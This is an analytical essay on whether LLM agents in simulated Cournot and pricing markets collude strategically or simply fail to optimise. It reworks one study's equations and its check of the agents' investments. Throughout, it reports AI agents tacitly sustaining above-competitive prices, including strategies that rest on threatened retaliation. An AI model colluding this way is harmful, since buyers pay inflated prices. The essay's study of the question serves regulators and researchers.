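# Telling strategic collusion from failure to optimise in LLM agents

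## High prices from strategy and high prices from error

Firms increasingly leave pricing and production decisions to software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms set prices for roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. When several such programs compete in a simulated market, they often end up charging more than the competitive price, an outcome economists call algorithmic collusion. Experiments with large language models (LLMs) have since produced the same outcome. The agents may charge high prices because each expects to lose by competing harder, or because they have failed to notice that competing harder would increase their profits.

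### Two firms that produce too little

In this example, two firms sell the same good. The price equals 100 divided by their total output, and each unit costs 0.50 to make. These numbers come from the market in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), where language models ran competing firms, but the example leaves out that market's investment decision. Each firm makes 25 units in every period, as in the first row below.

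| Output of firm A | Output of firm B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 2.00 | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| 45.7 | 25 | 1.41 | 41.79 | 22.86 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |

Firm A could raise its output to 45.7 units and earn 4.29 more. It never does, and neither does firm B.

Each firm may expect the other to respond to any increase in output by sharply raising its own. The extra 4.29 would then last one period, and the low profits after it would last much longer. But the firms may have no such expectation. Early on, both may have happened to try 50 units in the same period. Each would have seen its profit drop to 25, concluded that producing more is a bad idea, and never tried again, even though the conclusion is true only when both firms expand together. Something similar happens among learning algorithms. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), whose experiments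 Bichler and colleagues summarise, found that pricing algorithms sometimes explore prices in a correlated way and that high prices follow.

Both stories produce the same record of outputs, prices and profits. They differ over what would happen after a deviation that nobody made.

The fact that the two firms each earn 37.50 instead of 25 is not evidence of skill. Each firm benefits from the other's restraint, whatever the reason for it, so if both make the same mistake, both earn more than they would have if both had optimised.

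The same problem arises in real markets. Assad and co-authors found that margins rose by 28% in German petrol markets with two stations once both had adopted pricing software, while prices in local monopolies did not change. This suggests that the software weakened competition, but Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic collusion* that studies of this kind typically cannot identify the mechanism behind the high prices.

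### The one-period equilibrium as a benchmark

The two firms above are in *quantity competition*, also called Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to make and total output determines the price. High prices in such a market come from sustained underproduction, as *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) notes. In *price competition*, or Bertrand competition, firms set their own prices and buyers choose among them. Suppose a good costs 1 to make and buyers want one unit in total, for which they will pay up to 2. Two sellers who both charge 2 split the demand and earn 0.50 each. If one drops its price to 1.90, it takes all the demand and earns 0.90. The other then has reason to undercut in turn, and this continues until the price falls to cost.

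A firm's *best response* is the choice that earns it the most, given what its rivals do. Against a rival that makes 25 units it is 45.7 units, and against a rival that makes 50 it is 50. The pair 50 and 50 is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which every firm is already playing a best response. A *supracompetitive price* is one above the one-period Nash equilibrium price, whatever its cause. In the example this means any price above 1. (Note that the benchmark is not the cost of production. Two firms in quantity competition keep some market power even in equilibrium, which is why the price there is 1 and not 0.50.)

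Most of the literature measures algorithmic collusion against this one-period equilibrium. It is a sensible benchmark because anyone who knows the demand and the costs can compute it. But firms usually compete repeatedly, so rational firms could also behave in other ways.

When the same firms play the same market over and over, economists speak of a *repeated game*. How much the future counts depends on the *discount factor*, the weight from 0 to 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 10 next period is worth 9 today. Now let both firms follow a simple rule: make 25 units as long as the other does, and make 50 forever once it has made more. A firm that deviates gains 4.29 at once and then loses 12.50 in every later period. Writing δ for the discount factor, restraint pays if

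4.29 ≤ 12.50 × δ / (1 − δ),

which holds whenever δ is at least about 0.26. The threat is also believable, since a firm whose rival makes 50 units can do no better than to make 50 itself. For all but very impatient firms, then, 25 units is a poor choice against the rival's current output and the best choice against the rival's whole strategy. In both stories each firm forgoes the same 4.29 per period. If the threat is real, this is the cost of keeping a profitable arrangement alive, and if it is not, the money is simply lost.

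This reasoning applies only if there is no known last period. If both firms knew which period was the last, neither would lose anything by expanding in that period. If the firms were also fully rational and the market had a single one-period equilibrium, the same would then hold for the period before, and so on back to the first, so neither firm would ever hold back.

By the folk theorem, if firms are patient enough, a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria of the repeated game, including many that are better for every firm than the one-period equilibrium. *Tacit collusion* is restraint that firms sustain in this way without an agreement. In the OECD's definition, which Bichler and colleagues quote, competitors maintain it "by recognizing their mutual interdependence". Two managers who meet and agree to make 25 units each are colluding explicitly. If they never speak, and each makes 25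 units because they foresee how the other would respond to a higher output, the collusion is tacit.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues call collusion *genuine* when anticipated retaliation by rivals keeps the algorithms' prices high, and *spurious* when prices stay high because the algorithms are missing opportunities to earn more. An algorithm with no memory cannot make today's price depend on yesterday's, so it cannot punish a rival for cutting prices. An algorithm with a discount factor near zero gives future profits almost no weight, so the threat of punishment does not deter it. In either case the only equilibrium is the competitive one, so a high price must come from a failure to optimise. Simulated pricing algorithms have nonetheless settled on high prices in both cases.

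The distinction builds on Harrington (2018), *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, which defines collusion for legal purposes as firms using strategies that reward a firm for abiding by the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing from it. Collusion results in high prices, but high prices can also arise without it. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, adopt this definition and build a model of algorithmic pricing that closes every channel for explicit or implicit collusion. The model nevertheless keeps producing the outcome a cartel would choose.

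Harrington also co-authored a much broader definition. Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn (2024) judged it premature to define algorithmic collusion precisely, but provisionally said it occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes without humans having designed them to do so. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) use the term in this sense in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. The definition does not require punishment, or even competence. The two firms stuck at 25 units because of a misread experiment would count, provided they were learning algorithms and nobody had designed them to produce that outcome.

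The case for the broad definition is that buyers pay the same high price whether it comes from strategy or error. Another paper by Abada and co-authors makes nearly the same argument, that the harm comes from the prices and not from the policies behind them. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) contrasts that passage with Harrington's definition. Errors can also persist. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes algorithms that, with positive probability, lock in supracompetitive prices forever, in a form that tests for punishment can miss. These points give regulators a good reason to care about spurious collusion, but no reason to infer strategy from a high price. A finding of "collusion" under the broad definition therefore leaves the mechanism open.

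The genuine/spurious distinction also leaves out some cases, so ruling out error does not by itself establish collusion. Arunachaleswaran and co-authors (2025) showed that very simple strategies without threats can sustain high prices as a Nash equilibrium of a repeated pricing game. Neither seller could earn more by changing its own strategy, so the high price is not spurious, but no threat sustains it, so it is not genuine either. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that this is not collusion, because one of the two players behaves competitively.

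A mistaken fear of retaliation is harder to classify. Suppose firm A makes 25 units because it expects a price war if it makes more, but firm B would not respond. A anticipates retaliation, as in genuine collusion, but also misses an opportunity, as in spurious collusion. By Harrington's criterion this is not collusion, because B's strategy contains no punishment. The case may matter more for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about price wars, than for older algorithms, which start with no information about markets.

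### Three things "deliberate" can mean

Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that their agents' low production was a "deliberate strategic choice rather than inability to optimize". *Deliberate* can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The weakest claim is that the agent *could have done otherwise*, meaning that it was able to find the more profitable quantity and did not choose it. Showing that the same agent finds the best response in a market where collusion is impossible might support this. But a language model could be capable of working out that 45.7 units is best and still repeat last period's 25 out of something like habit, which would be neither inability nor strategy.

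A stronger claim is that the agent's behaviour *responds to incentives*. If an agent holds back from expanding because it would lose more from retaliation than it would gain, it should expand once retaliation becomes impossible or future profits no longer matter to it. Genuine collusion requires at least this response to incentives. Calvano and colleagues found it in algorithms that explored at random. The algorithms priced competitively when the discount factor was low and earned more than 80% of monopoly profits when it was high enough.

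The third claim is that the agent *represents the plan*. This means that a state in its reasoning or internal workings amounts to "if I produce more, the other firm will retaliate, so I will not", and that this state helps to cause the choice. An agent can respond to incentives without such a state. Calvano and colleagues study algorithms that store estimated values for actions and learn by trial and error, without "an analytical comprehension of the strategic environment". An agent might also represent the plan without responding to incentives, for example by writing at length about avoiding price wars and then making 25 units whatever the incentives are.

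When people talk about managers colluding deliberately, they assume that the managers could have produced more, that they followed a collusive strategy, and that they had a plan. This is reasonable, since people who hold back output for fear of a price war usually know that they are doing it. A software agent, however, can have one of these properties without the others. Harrington's criterion concerns strategies, and an agent can meet it without representing anything. Evidence that an agent *could* have produced more does not show that it meets this criterion, let alone that it had a plan.

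### Why the cause matters

A firm that prices high by mistake forgoes profit (4.29 per period in the example), so its owner has good reason to replace the software. More exploration, a more capable model or market pressure should bring the price down. If the collusion is genuine, the owner has nothing to fix, and a better optimiser may even recognise sooner that keeping prices high is profitable, or punish deviations more reliably.

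There is some evidence from older algorithms that sophistication reduces spurious collusion but makes genuine collusion easier to learn. Calvano and colleagues review work in which algorithms that update all their estimates at once, instead of one at a time, are less prone to spurious collusion. They also cite Frick, whose more sophisticated learning algorithms came to collude genuinely, and did so much faster than simpler ones. It is unsettled which effect is larger overall. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, leave open whether algorithmic sophistication drives supracompetitive profits. In October 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects* still described it as disputed whether the high prices of learning algorithms reflect coordination or an artefact of exploration. For language models, Fish and colleagues report that high prices persist with GPT-5.2, which is far more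 capable than the models they first tested. We would not expect this if the high prices came from simple incompetence. The result does not show that the newer model colludes genuinely, though, since a mistaken fear of price wars could also persist in a more capable model.

The remedies differ too. Harrington argues that collusion by pricing software without human intervention does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements in restraint of trade, and he wants the law to cover it. A ban on reward-punishment strategies would do that without affecting two firms whose software sets high prices by error.

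A regulator may not need to know why prices are high. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses an audit, due to Hartline and co-authors, that tests whether a seller could have earned noticeably more in hindsight by replacing each price it used with some other price. A seller that passes counts as competitive. The audit flags a seller that fails, whether it is running a bad algorithm or one that has learned a collusive strategy such as tit-for-tat (match whatever the rival did last). This may well be enough to catch high prices, although the audit can wrongly clear a seller when the regulator does not know the seller's true costs. It cannot help predict how the next, more capable generation of agents will affect prices, because that depends on why current prices are high.

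## The simulated market and what the language models did in it

Deshpande and Jacobson base their case for deliberate restraint on a simulated market. The earlier example, with two firms making 25 units each, used a reduced version of it. In the two-firm experiments, the market is three times as large as in that example, and the firms also decide how much to invest in lowering their costs.

### Price, cost and profit

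In each period, every firm chooses an output q and an investment b, at the same time as its rivals. Total output Q then determines the price:

p = A / Q

The constant A sets the size of the market and equals 300 in the two-firm runs. If each firm makes 150 units, the price is 1.

Investment reduces w, the cost of making one unit:

w = k₁ · b^0.5 + 1, with k₁ ≈ −0.129

A firm's cost per unit is 1 if it invests nothing and 0.50 if it invests 15, the maximum allowed. Because of the square root, the first units of investment reduce the cost most, and investing 3.75, a quarter of the maximum, already lowers it to 0.75. The maximum is 20% of the firm's baseline profit of 75 and stays the same however much the firm later earns. Each investment lowers costs for only one period, so a firm must invest again every period to keep them low.

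Profit is what the firm earns on its sales minus what it invests:

profit = (p − w) · q − b

With 150 units each, full investment and a price of 1, each firm earns (1 − 0.50) × 150 − 15 = 60.

Nothing carries over between periods, neither capital nor unsold stock, so the firms play the same one-period game repeatedly. The past matters only because the agents have a record of it. If a firm's output depends on what its rival did in the previous period, that dependence must come from the agent, not the market.

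### How the starting point became the equilibrium

Deshpande and Jacobson picked a price and a set of market shares, assumed that these were the equilibrium, and worked out what the costs would have to be. Economists building such a model usually start with a cost curve and then solve for the equilibrium.

If a firm makes one more unit, it earns the price p on that unit, but the price of each of its other units falls by p/Q. Its revenue therefore rises by p · (1 − q/Q), which must equal the cost of the unit at the firm's best output. At a price of 1, the unit cost must then be 1 minus the firm's market share, q/Q. Two equal firms would each need a unit cost of 0.50, and a firm with 35% of the market would need a unit cost of 0.65.

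These costs imply a profit before investment, which for each of the two equal firms is (1 − 0.50) × 150 = 75. Deshpande and Jacobson then assumed that every firm invests 20% of this baseline profit, here 15. This gives one point on the cost curve: an investment of 15 goes with a cost of 0.50. Firms with other market shares give other points, and all of them lie on the curve

w = 1 − √(b / 0.2Q̂),

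where Q̂ is total output at the starting point. With Q̂ = 300 this is the cost formula above.

Deshpande and Jacobson prove that no firm would want to leave the starting point once it can choose its investment freely, provided no firm has more than 95% of the market. Investing less saves money but raises the firm's unit cost. For example, if a firm halves its investment to 7.50 while its rival stays at 150 units, the firm's unit cost rises to about 0.65. Even if it then picks the best output for that cost, about 114 units, it earns roughly 48 instead of 60.

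In the Nash equilibrium of the two-firm market, each firm produces 150, invests 15 and earns a profit of 60, and the price is 1. The equilibrium investment is also the largest one allowed, so a firm that always invests as much as it can will match it without any calculation.

### What the agents knew

In every period, each LLM agent received a record of its own outputs, investments, unit costs and profits in all earlier periods, along with the market's total output and price. The prompt also stated the number of firms. It did not give the equations or the rivals' costs or investments, or indicate whether the rivals were language models.

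The agents could have filled some of these gaps with simple arithmetic. In a two-firm market, each agent could monitor its rival perfectly by subtracting its own output from total output. With five firms, an agent could only infer the combined output of its four rivals, and could not tell which of them had expanded. Price times total output is 300 in every period, so a competent agent could have inferred the demand curve after a few observations and worked out its best response early in the run. This does not establish whether GPT-4 did anything like this.

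Deshpande and Jacobson adapted their prompt from the one Fish and colleagues used in their pricing experiments. The model has to write brief observations, then new content for two text files, and finally two numbers, an output and an investment percentage. The PLANS file is for strategies to test next, and the INSIGHTS file is for lessons about the strategies tried so far. Both start empty. Whatever the model writes replaces the old content, and the prompt includes a warning to copy over anything worth keeping. The files could carry a plan such as "return to 150 units if the other firm goes above 100" from one period to the next. Apart from these files, the agent has only the market record to work from.

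Deshpande and Jacobson prompt the agent to make the maximum profit, to explore widely, and to settle on a strategy only once it is confident that the strategy earns the most. They do not tell it how many periods there will be, so the argument that restraint unravels from a known last period does not apply. They also do not specify whether it should maximise this period's profit or profit over time. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with two goods and told their agents to maximise long-run profits. They point out that nobody really knows how language models discount future payoffs, and that this may depend on the prompt. Deshpande and Jacobson's prompt therefore leaves it up to the model how patient the agents are, and genuine collusion requires patience.

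In the two-firm market, each agent reads in its prompt that last time it invested 20%, had a unit cost of 0.50, and produced about 150 units at a price of 1. These are the Nash equilibrium values, although they are not labelled as such. An agent could play the equilibrium by repeating them, without working anything out, so investment close to the equilibrium level is weak evidence that an agent understood the market.

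Low output, by contrast, cannot be left over from a bad starting point, because the agents had to move away from the stated 150 units to reach it. The instruction to explore, or some other phrase in the prompt, could still have caused it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* reviews earlier experiments with LLM agents and notes that the degree of collusion is sensitive to seemingly innocuous wording. Deshpande and Jacobson used one template throughout, so their results do not show how much the behaviour depends on its wording.

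### Two firms run by GPT-4

Deshpande and Jacobson ran their experiments between August 2024 and March 2025. They used GPT-4 for the markets with only LLM agents. It had done better than GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o against other kinds of opponent. They ran the two-firm market nine times, for 300 periods each, and averaged the last 50 periods of each run.

Investment stayed near the equilibrium level and fell no lower than about 80% of it. At 80%, a firm invests 12 instead of 15 and pays about 0.55 per unit instead of 0.50. Output deviated far more and was often only about half the Nash level. Average prices ranged from 110% to over 180% of the Nash price, and at times exceeded 200%. In the run the paper shows in detail, the price climbs gradually and then stays within a range.

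(The paper's abstract has prices reaching 200% *above* the Nash level, which would mean a price of 3. The body has them reaching 200% *of* the Nash level, which means a price of 2. The second figure fits the output data, since at half the Nash output the price is exactly 2.)

Since p = 300/Q, the price and output figures follow from each other and amount to one finding. A price of 1.10 means a total output of about 273 units, and a price of 1.80 means about 167. Output was below the equilibrium in all nine runs, by between roughly a tenth and almost a half. That consistency is hard to put down to chance, but the same model with the same prompt ran both firms every time, so a shared quirk would also have pushed all nine runs the same way.

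Profits were typically above the Nash level, though the two firms did not always benefit equally. Deshpande and Jacobson call this pattern "sustained tacit collusion" and support the label with two checks, one on the investments and one on whether the models could reach the equilibrium.

### Five and six firms

The firms in the five-firm market differ in size. Their costs are derived in the same way, but with A = 1,000, so larger firms have lower unit costs.

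| Market share | Nash output | Unit cost | Nash profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 350 | 0.65 | 98 |
| 25% | 250 | 0.75 | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.80 | 32 |
| 15% | 150 | 0.85 | 18 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.95 | 2 |

Deshpande and Jacobson ran this market three times. Average prices were 12% to 32% above Nash, so total output was about 11% to 24% below it. The four largest firms consistently produced less than their Nash output, while the smallest produced more. Every firm earned at least its Nash profit, and the smallest earned more than twice its Nash profit.

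Deshpande and Jacobson interpret the smallest firm as a free rider that takes advantage of the high price the larger firms sustain and judges itself too small to upset the arrangement. The profit figure gives this little support, because the firm could have quadrupled its profit without making any such judgement. At the Nash price, it makes only 0.05 on each unit before investment, so even a small price rise increases its profit sharply. If the price rises to 1.12 and the firm keeps making 50 units, its profit goes from 2 to 8.

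The outputs are more informative. If GPT-4 had a fixed tendency to produce little, the smallest firm should have produced little as well. Deshpande and Jacobson make this argument, which counts against the simplest version of the error explanation but does not rule out others. Suppose agents try similar quantities whatever the size of their firm, say between 100 and 300 units. Large firms would then tend to produce less than their Nash output, and a firm with a Nash output of 50 would produce more, even if no agent considered what the others were doing.

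In the six-firm market, the firms' shares ranged from 4.6% to 31.4%. Prices averaged over a run were up to 15% above the Nash level, and prices in the last 50 periods were roughly 8% to 20% above it. The three largest firms almost always produced less than their Nash output, while some of the others stayed close to theirs. Investments were mostly 90% to 100% of the Nash level.

The price increase was thus largest with two firms and smallest with six. One would expect this pattern from either collusion or error. Collusion tends to weaken as the number of firms grows. Errors matter less in larger markets because, when many firms make independent mistakes, some produce too much and others too little, which partly offset each other in the total. With only three runs for each of the larger markets, the pattern is suggestive at best.

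### Why high profits do not reveal the cause

In this market, total revenue is price times total output, or (A/Q) × Q = A. With two firms, it is 300 however much they produce. Puu (2008) explains in *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* that this kind of demand curve arises when buyers spend a fixed total budget on the good. If output falls by half, they still pay 300 but get half as many units.

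The firms' joint profit is therefore 300 minus their costs. If both invest fully, they spend 30 on investment and 0.50 on each unit, which leaves

joint profit = 270 − 0.5Q.

Every unit that the firms do not make adds 0.50 to their joint profit, regardless of which firm leaves it out or why. If the firms have different costs, moving output from the lower-cost firm to the higher-cost one can cancel some of this gain. The table shows the effect on each firm's profit.

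| Output of firm A | Output of firm B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 1.00 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 100 | 150 | 1.20 | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.50 | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| 75 | 75 | 2.00 | 97.50 | 97.50 | 195 |

In the second row, firm A has cut its output by a third for no good reason. The mistake costs A 5 and earns B an extra 30. If B makes the same mistake, both earn 85, well above the 60 they would earn at the equilibrium.

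Two firms that experiment at the same time can wrongly learn to cut output, just as they can wrongly learn not to expand in the earlier example. Suppose A goes from 150 to 140 units in the same period that B happens to go from 150 to 100. A's profit jumps from 60 to 90, and A may conclude that its own cut was a good idea. But it would also have earned 90 by staying at 150. A careful agent could discover this by calculating B's output from the total, but a less careful one might keep cutting.

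Programs much simpler than GPT-4 produce the same pattern. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites simulations of quantity competition in which firms following simple adaptive rules drifted towards near-monopoly output. Fish and colleagues cite work by Waltman and Kaymak, also on quantity competition, in which firms using Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error algorithm, produced too little and earned more than the competitive profit.

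Erratic output would raise the average price even if it had no downward tendency. If total output alternates between 200 and 400 units, it averages 300, the Nash level, but the price alternates between 1.50 and 0.75 and averages 1.125. This effect could account for some of the smaller price increases. It cannot explain the larger ones, because output would have to swing between 100 and 500 to produce an average price of 1.80, and the agents' average output was well below the Nash level.

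Many studies of algorithmic collusion compare prices or profits with both the Nash equilibrium and what a monopolist or a perfect cartel would achieve. The second comparison is not possible here because revenue is fixed and output is costly, so two colluding firms always do better by producing less. Tramontana, Gardini and Puu (2010), in *Global bifurcations in a piecewise-smooth Cournot duopoly game*, show that a monopolist would do best by producing nothing and selling it at an infinite price. They call this solution purely formal and note that the same problem arises for collusion. So although a price of 2 is twice the competitive price, it cannot be expressed as a fraction of the way to full collusion.

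It also means that firms in this market can never restrict output so much that their joint profit falls. In most markets they can, and the lost profit would reveal the mistake. Lin and colleagues used a market of this usual kind, where the price of each good is 100 minus half of its total output. Each of the two firms could make one good at a cost of 40 per unit and the other at 50. In a perfect cartel, each firm would make 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other. If both firms made fewer than 60, both would earn less.

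In the run that Lin and colleagues describe in detail, with GPT-4.1 running both firms, each agent became the only seller of one good. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to about 73% of its level at the Nash equilibrium. A perfect cartel would have lowered it to about 67%, so these agents caused most of the drop that a cartel would have. Random error explains landing this close to a specific target less naturally than it explains producing too little in a market where less is always better.

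Lin and colleagues observe that the agents never re-entered a market they had left, even though re-entry would have raised their profits in the short run. At the cartel's output, a firm could have earned an extra 200 per round by selling 20 units of its rival's good, on top of the 1,800 it made from its own. They take this to suggest that the agents understood re-entry would provoke retaliation. But an agent that left the market early on, saw its profits rise, and never considered going back would have produced the same record.

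## Checking whether each investment was the best available

High profits in this market could result from either strategy or error, so Deshpande and Jacobson looked for evidence in the agents' investments. If GPT-4 could work out how much to invest, its low output is less likely to be due to an inability to optimise.

### The check and its results

Deshpande and Jacobson describe the check in a few lines. Written out as an algorithm, it has four steps for each firm in each period:

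1. Take the firm's output and the market price from the record.
2. Compute the profit the firm would have earned at every investment open to it, from 0 to 15 in the two-firm market.
3. Find the investment with the highest profit.
4. Compare it with the investment the agent made.

For example, suppose both firms make 90 units, so the price is 1.67. A firm that invests nothing pays 1 per unit and earns 60. Investing 3.75 would raise its profit to 78.75, and investing the full 15 would raise it to 90. The best investment is therefore 15.

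In the two-firm runs, the maximum was the best investment in all 5,400 decisions (two firms, 300 periods, nine runs). In the five-firm runs, it was best in 99.8% of 4,500 decisions, with about nine exceptions.

Both figures come from step 3. Deshpande and Jacobson give no comparable figure for step 4. Apart from the averages already described, they say only that firms in the five-firm market "almost always" chose the Nash investment.

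### Why good investment could count against incompetence

GPT-4 chose its investment and its output in the same reply, from the same market record and under the same instruction to maximise profit. Its investments stayed close to the best available, while its output was often only half the equilibrium level. An agent that cannot do the arithmetic, or that ignores feedback, should get both decisions wrong, so the low output does not look like the result of a general inability to optimise.

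Strategy also has no role in the investment decision. Rivals see total output and the price, neither of which shows how much a firm has invested. A firm therefore cannot use investment to punish a rival or signal restraint, and investing more will not provoke retaliation. Since it has no strategic reason to invest less than the best amount, a firm that does so is either experimenting or making a mistake. Output is the only decision in which holding back could be profitable. If an agent invests optimally but departs from the optimum when choosing output, strategy is a natural explanation. Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that this combination "reveals sophisticated strategic reasoning".

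This is a reasonable argument, but it only works if the investment decision is hard enough for success to demonstrate skill.

### When the maximum is the best investment

The following calculation uses only Deshpande and Jacobson's equations to find how far a firm's output must fall before full investment stops paying. Their paper gives neither the calculation nor the result.

Once the firms have chosen their outputs, the price is fixed, so an investment affects profit only through the firm's own costs. In the two-firm market, investing b lowers the cost of each unit by √(b/60). A firm that makes q units therefore gains

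q × √(b/60) − b

compared with investing nothing. One more unit of investment adds q / (2√(60b)) to this and costs 1. The addition shrinks as b grows, so if the last unit the firm can buy pays for itself, all the earlier ones do too. At the maximum of 15, the last unit adds q/60. Full investment is thus the best choice whenever the firm makes at least 60 units, which is 40% of its Nash output. The rival's output does not appear anywhere in the calculation.

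| Output | Gain from investing 3.75 | Gain from investing 12 | Gain from investing 15 | Best investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 33.75 | 55.08 | 60.00 | 15 |
| 90 | 18.75 | 28.25 | 30.00 | 15 |
| 60 | 11.25 | 14.83 | 15.00 | 15 |
| 30 | 3.75 | 1.42 | 0.00 | 3.75 |

The 40% threshold also applies to every firm in the larger markets. In the five-firm market, the threshold is 140 units for the largest firm and 20 for the smallest.

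Deshpande and Jacobson claim too much when they call full investment "a dominant strategy regardless of the quantity produced". They reason that a lower unit cost increases the margin on every unit sold, but the firm pays for the investment however few units it makes. At 30 units, investing 15 gains nothing, and below that it is worse than not investing. Their five-firm result also contradicts the claim, since a dominant strategy would have been best in every decision. In the nine or so exceptions, the firm presumably made less than 40% of its Nash output.

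(This assumes that step 2 holds the firm's output fixed, which the paper does not specify. If the firm could also choose a new output along with each investment, full investment would be best in the two-firm market whenever the rival made between about 8 and 360 units. So the choice makes little difference here.)

### Simple rules that pass

With outputs held fixed, the perfect result in the two-firm runs means only that no firm ever made fewer than 60 units. The agents' investments don't affect the result. If GPT-4 had invested nothing for 300 periods while making 75 units, the check would still have found full investment optimal at every decision.

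Comparing the optimum with what the agents actually invested is more informative, but not by much. The best investment never changed, so a program that always invests the maximum would pass, as would one that repeats the 20% stated in the prompt. (The prompt gives that figure three times, twice as the limit and once as last period's investment.)

Either program would have invested better than GPT-4 did in some runs. Investing 12, the lowest two-firm average, instead of 15 costs a firm about 4.9 per period at 150 units and about 1.75 at 90 units. These are the smallest losses possible with an average investment of 12, because uneven investment costs more. For example, a firm that makes 150 units loses an average of 12 per period if it invests 15 in four periods out of five and nothing in the fifth. The losses are modest, but they come from errors in the easier of the two decisions, and strategy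 cannot explain those errors.

The agents did not simply repeat the 150 units in the prompt, so pure copying is unlikely to explain GPT-4's behaviour. But while they could move their output in either direction, they could not raise their investment above the stated amount.

The agents also got much clearer feedback on investment than on output. An agent that invests less sees its unit cost rise in the same period, whatever its rival does. In the earlier example, a firm that cut its output from 150 to 100 units while its rival stayed at 150 lost 5 in profit, about as much as it would lose by cutting its investment by a fifth. But if the rival cuts its own output to 140 in the same period, the first firm's profit stays at exactly 60 despite the mistake.

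An agent that can learn from clear feedback but struggles with noisy feedback would invest well and choose its output badly. Deshpande and Jacobson found this pattern, but they treat it as evidence against error.

### Tasks in which the best choice moves

GPT-4 did much worse on a decision whose best answer was neither at the edge of the range nor in the prompt. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave it a standard problem in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand and loses what it paid for any unsold units. Each unit sold for 12, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order was 225 when a unit cost 3 and 75 when it cost 9. GPT-4 ordered 182 and 175 on average, so its orders hardly changed even though the best order fell by two thirds.

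In the second case this is a serious mistake. A seller who ordered 175 units every round would lose about 84 per round on average, while one who ordered 75 would earn about 114. There was no rival, so neither collusion nor fear of a price war can explain the mistake. Liu and colleagues attribute it largely to anchoring on the average demand of about 150.

GPT-4 came within about 1.2% of the best order in another version of the task, where demand ranged from 901 to 1,200 and the prompt gave the formula for the optimum. With the original range of demand, the formula did not reliably correct its orders. The agents in the Cournot market had no formula. The tasks differ, so these results do not prove that GPT-4 could not find the best output in that market, but they show that it can make large and persistent errors in choosing a quantity, which the investment check was supposed to make implausible.

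Newer models have similar trouble. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with a simple textbook rule for ordering stock, and varied the cost of running out relative to the cost of holding too much. As running out became more costly, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% under the rule. Gemini 3 Flash, deciding alone, ordered cautiously throughout, and its share rose only from 74% to 76%.

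Comparing the model with a rule of a few lines of code also showed where the model was competent. Baek and colleagues scored profit as a share of an upper limit that no real seller could reach, so the model's score alone could not show whether a simple rule would do better. When demand was steady, the rule scored 0.80 and the model 0.65, partly because the model mistook noise for patterns. When demand trended upwards, the model scored 0.75 and the rule 0.63.

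*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) has the existing task closest to what the investment check needs. A single agent sets prices for 100 periods while the best price drifts or cycles, and it must learn the pattern from its own sales. Its score is its profit over the last 50 periods as a percentage of the most it could have earned.

| Model | One product | Ten products |
|---|---|---|
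| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96.8 | 71.9 |

The one-product scores look good, but GPT-5 scored 88.6 even though it followed the moving price rather poorly. Its notes were mostly about local exploration, while Gemini's contained estimates of the drift and the cycle. Profit often changes little near the optimum, so an agent can earn most of the available profit without understanding what moves the optimum. The check should therefore compare both the agent's profit and its choices with the optimum.

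It is also unclear how far skill at one such decision carries over to another. *AllocBench* (2026) reports that training a model to allocate an abstract budget can fail to improve its decisions about when to spend effort building a reusable tool. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), which tests how well models manage a company's resources over time, a model with 9 billion parameters clearly outperformed a related model with 397 billion. Both tasks are very different from a Cournot market, but the results give little support to the assumption that an agent that invests well must also be able to choose its output well.

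### A harder investment task

A small change to the market would make the check much more demanding. Suppose Deshpande and Jacobson had assumed that firms invest 40% of their baseline profit, not 20%, and had derived the cost curve in the same way. The maximum investment would be 30 instead of 15, but each firm would still make 150 units in equilibrium, at a unit cost of 0.50 and a price of 1. Full investment, however, would now be best only for a firm that makes at least 120 units. At 90 units the best investment would be about 17, and at 75 units about 12.

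An agent that knows how to optimise and restricts output on purpose should then reduce its investment to match. A program that always invests the maximum would waste about 4.2 per period at 75 units. In the original market, the agent and the program behave identically.

The experiment should also change the best investment while output stays the same, for example by varying the price of investment. If a unit of investment cost 1.50 in some periods instead of 1, the best investment at an output of 90 units would drop from about 17 to 7.5. The agents would have to notice the change and respond to it, as they must when a rival changes its output.

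The prompt should either leave out last period's investment or vary the starting value between runs. Varying it is better because this measures anchoring as well as guarding against it. If agents that start at 5 end up investing less than agents that start at 25, under otherwise identical conditions, they are not optimising. *AIM-Bench* (2025) measures something similar over 20 rounds of the stock-ordering problem, with average demand and the previous round's demand as the anchors.

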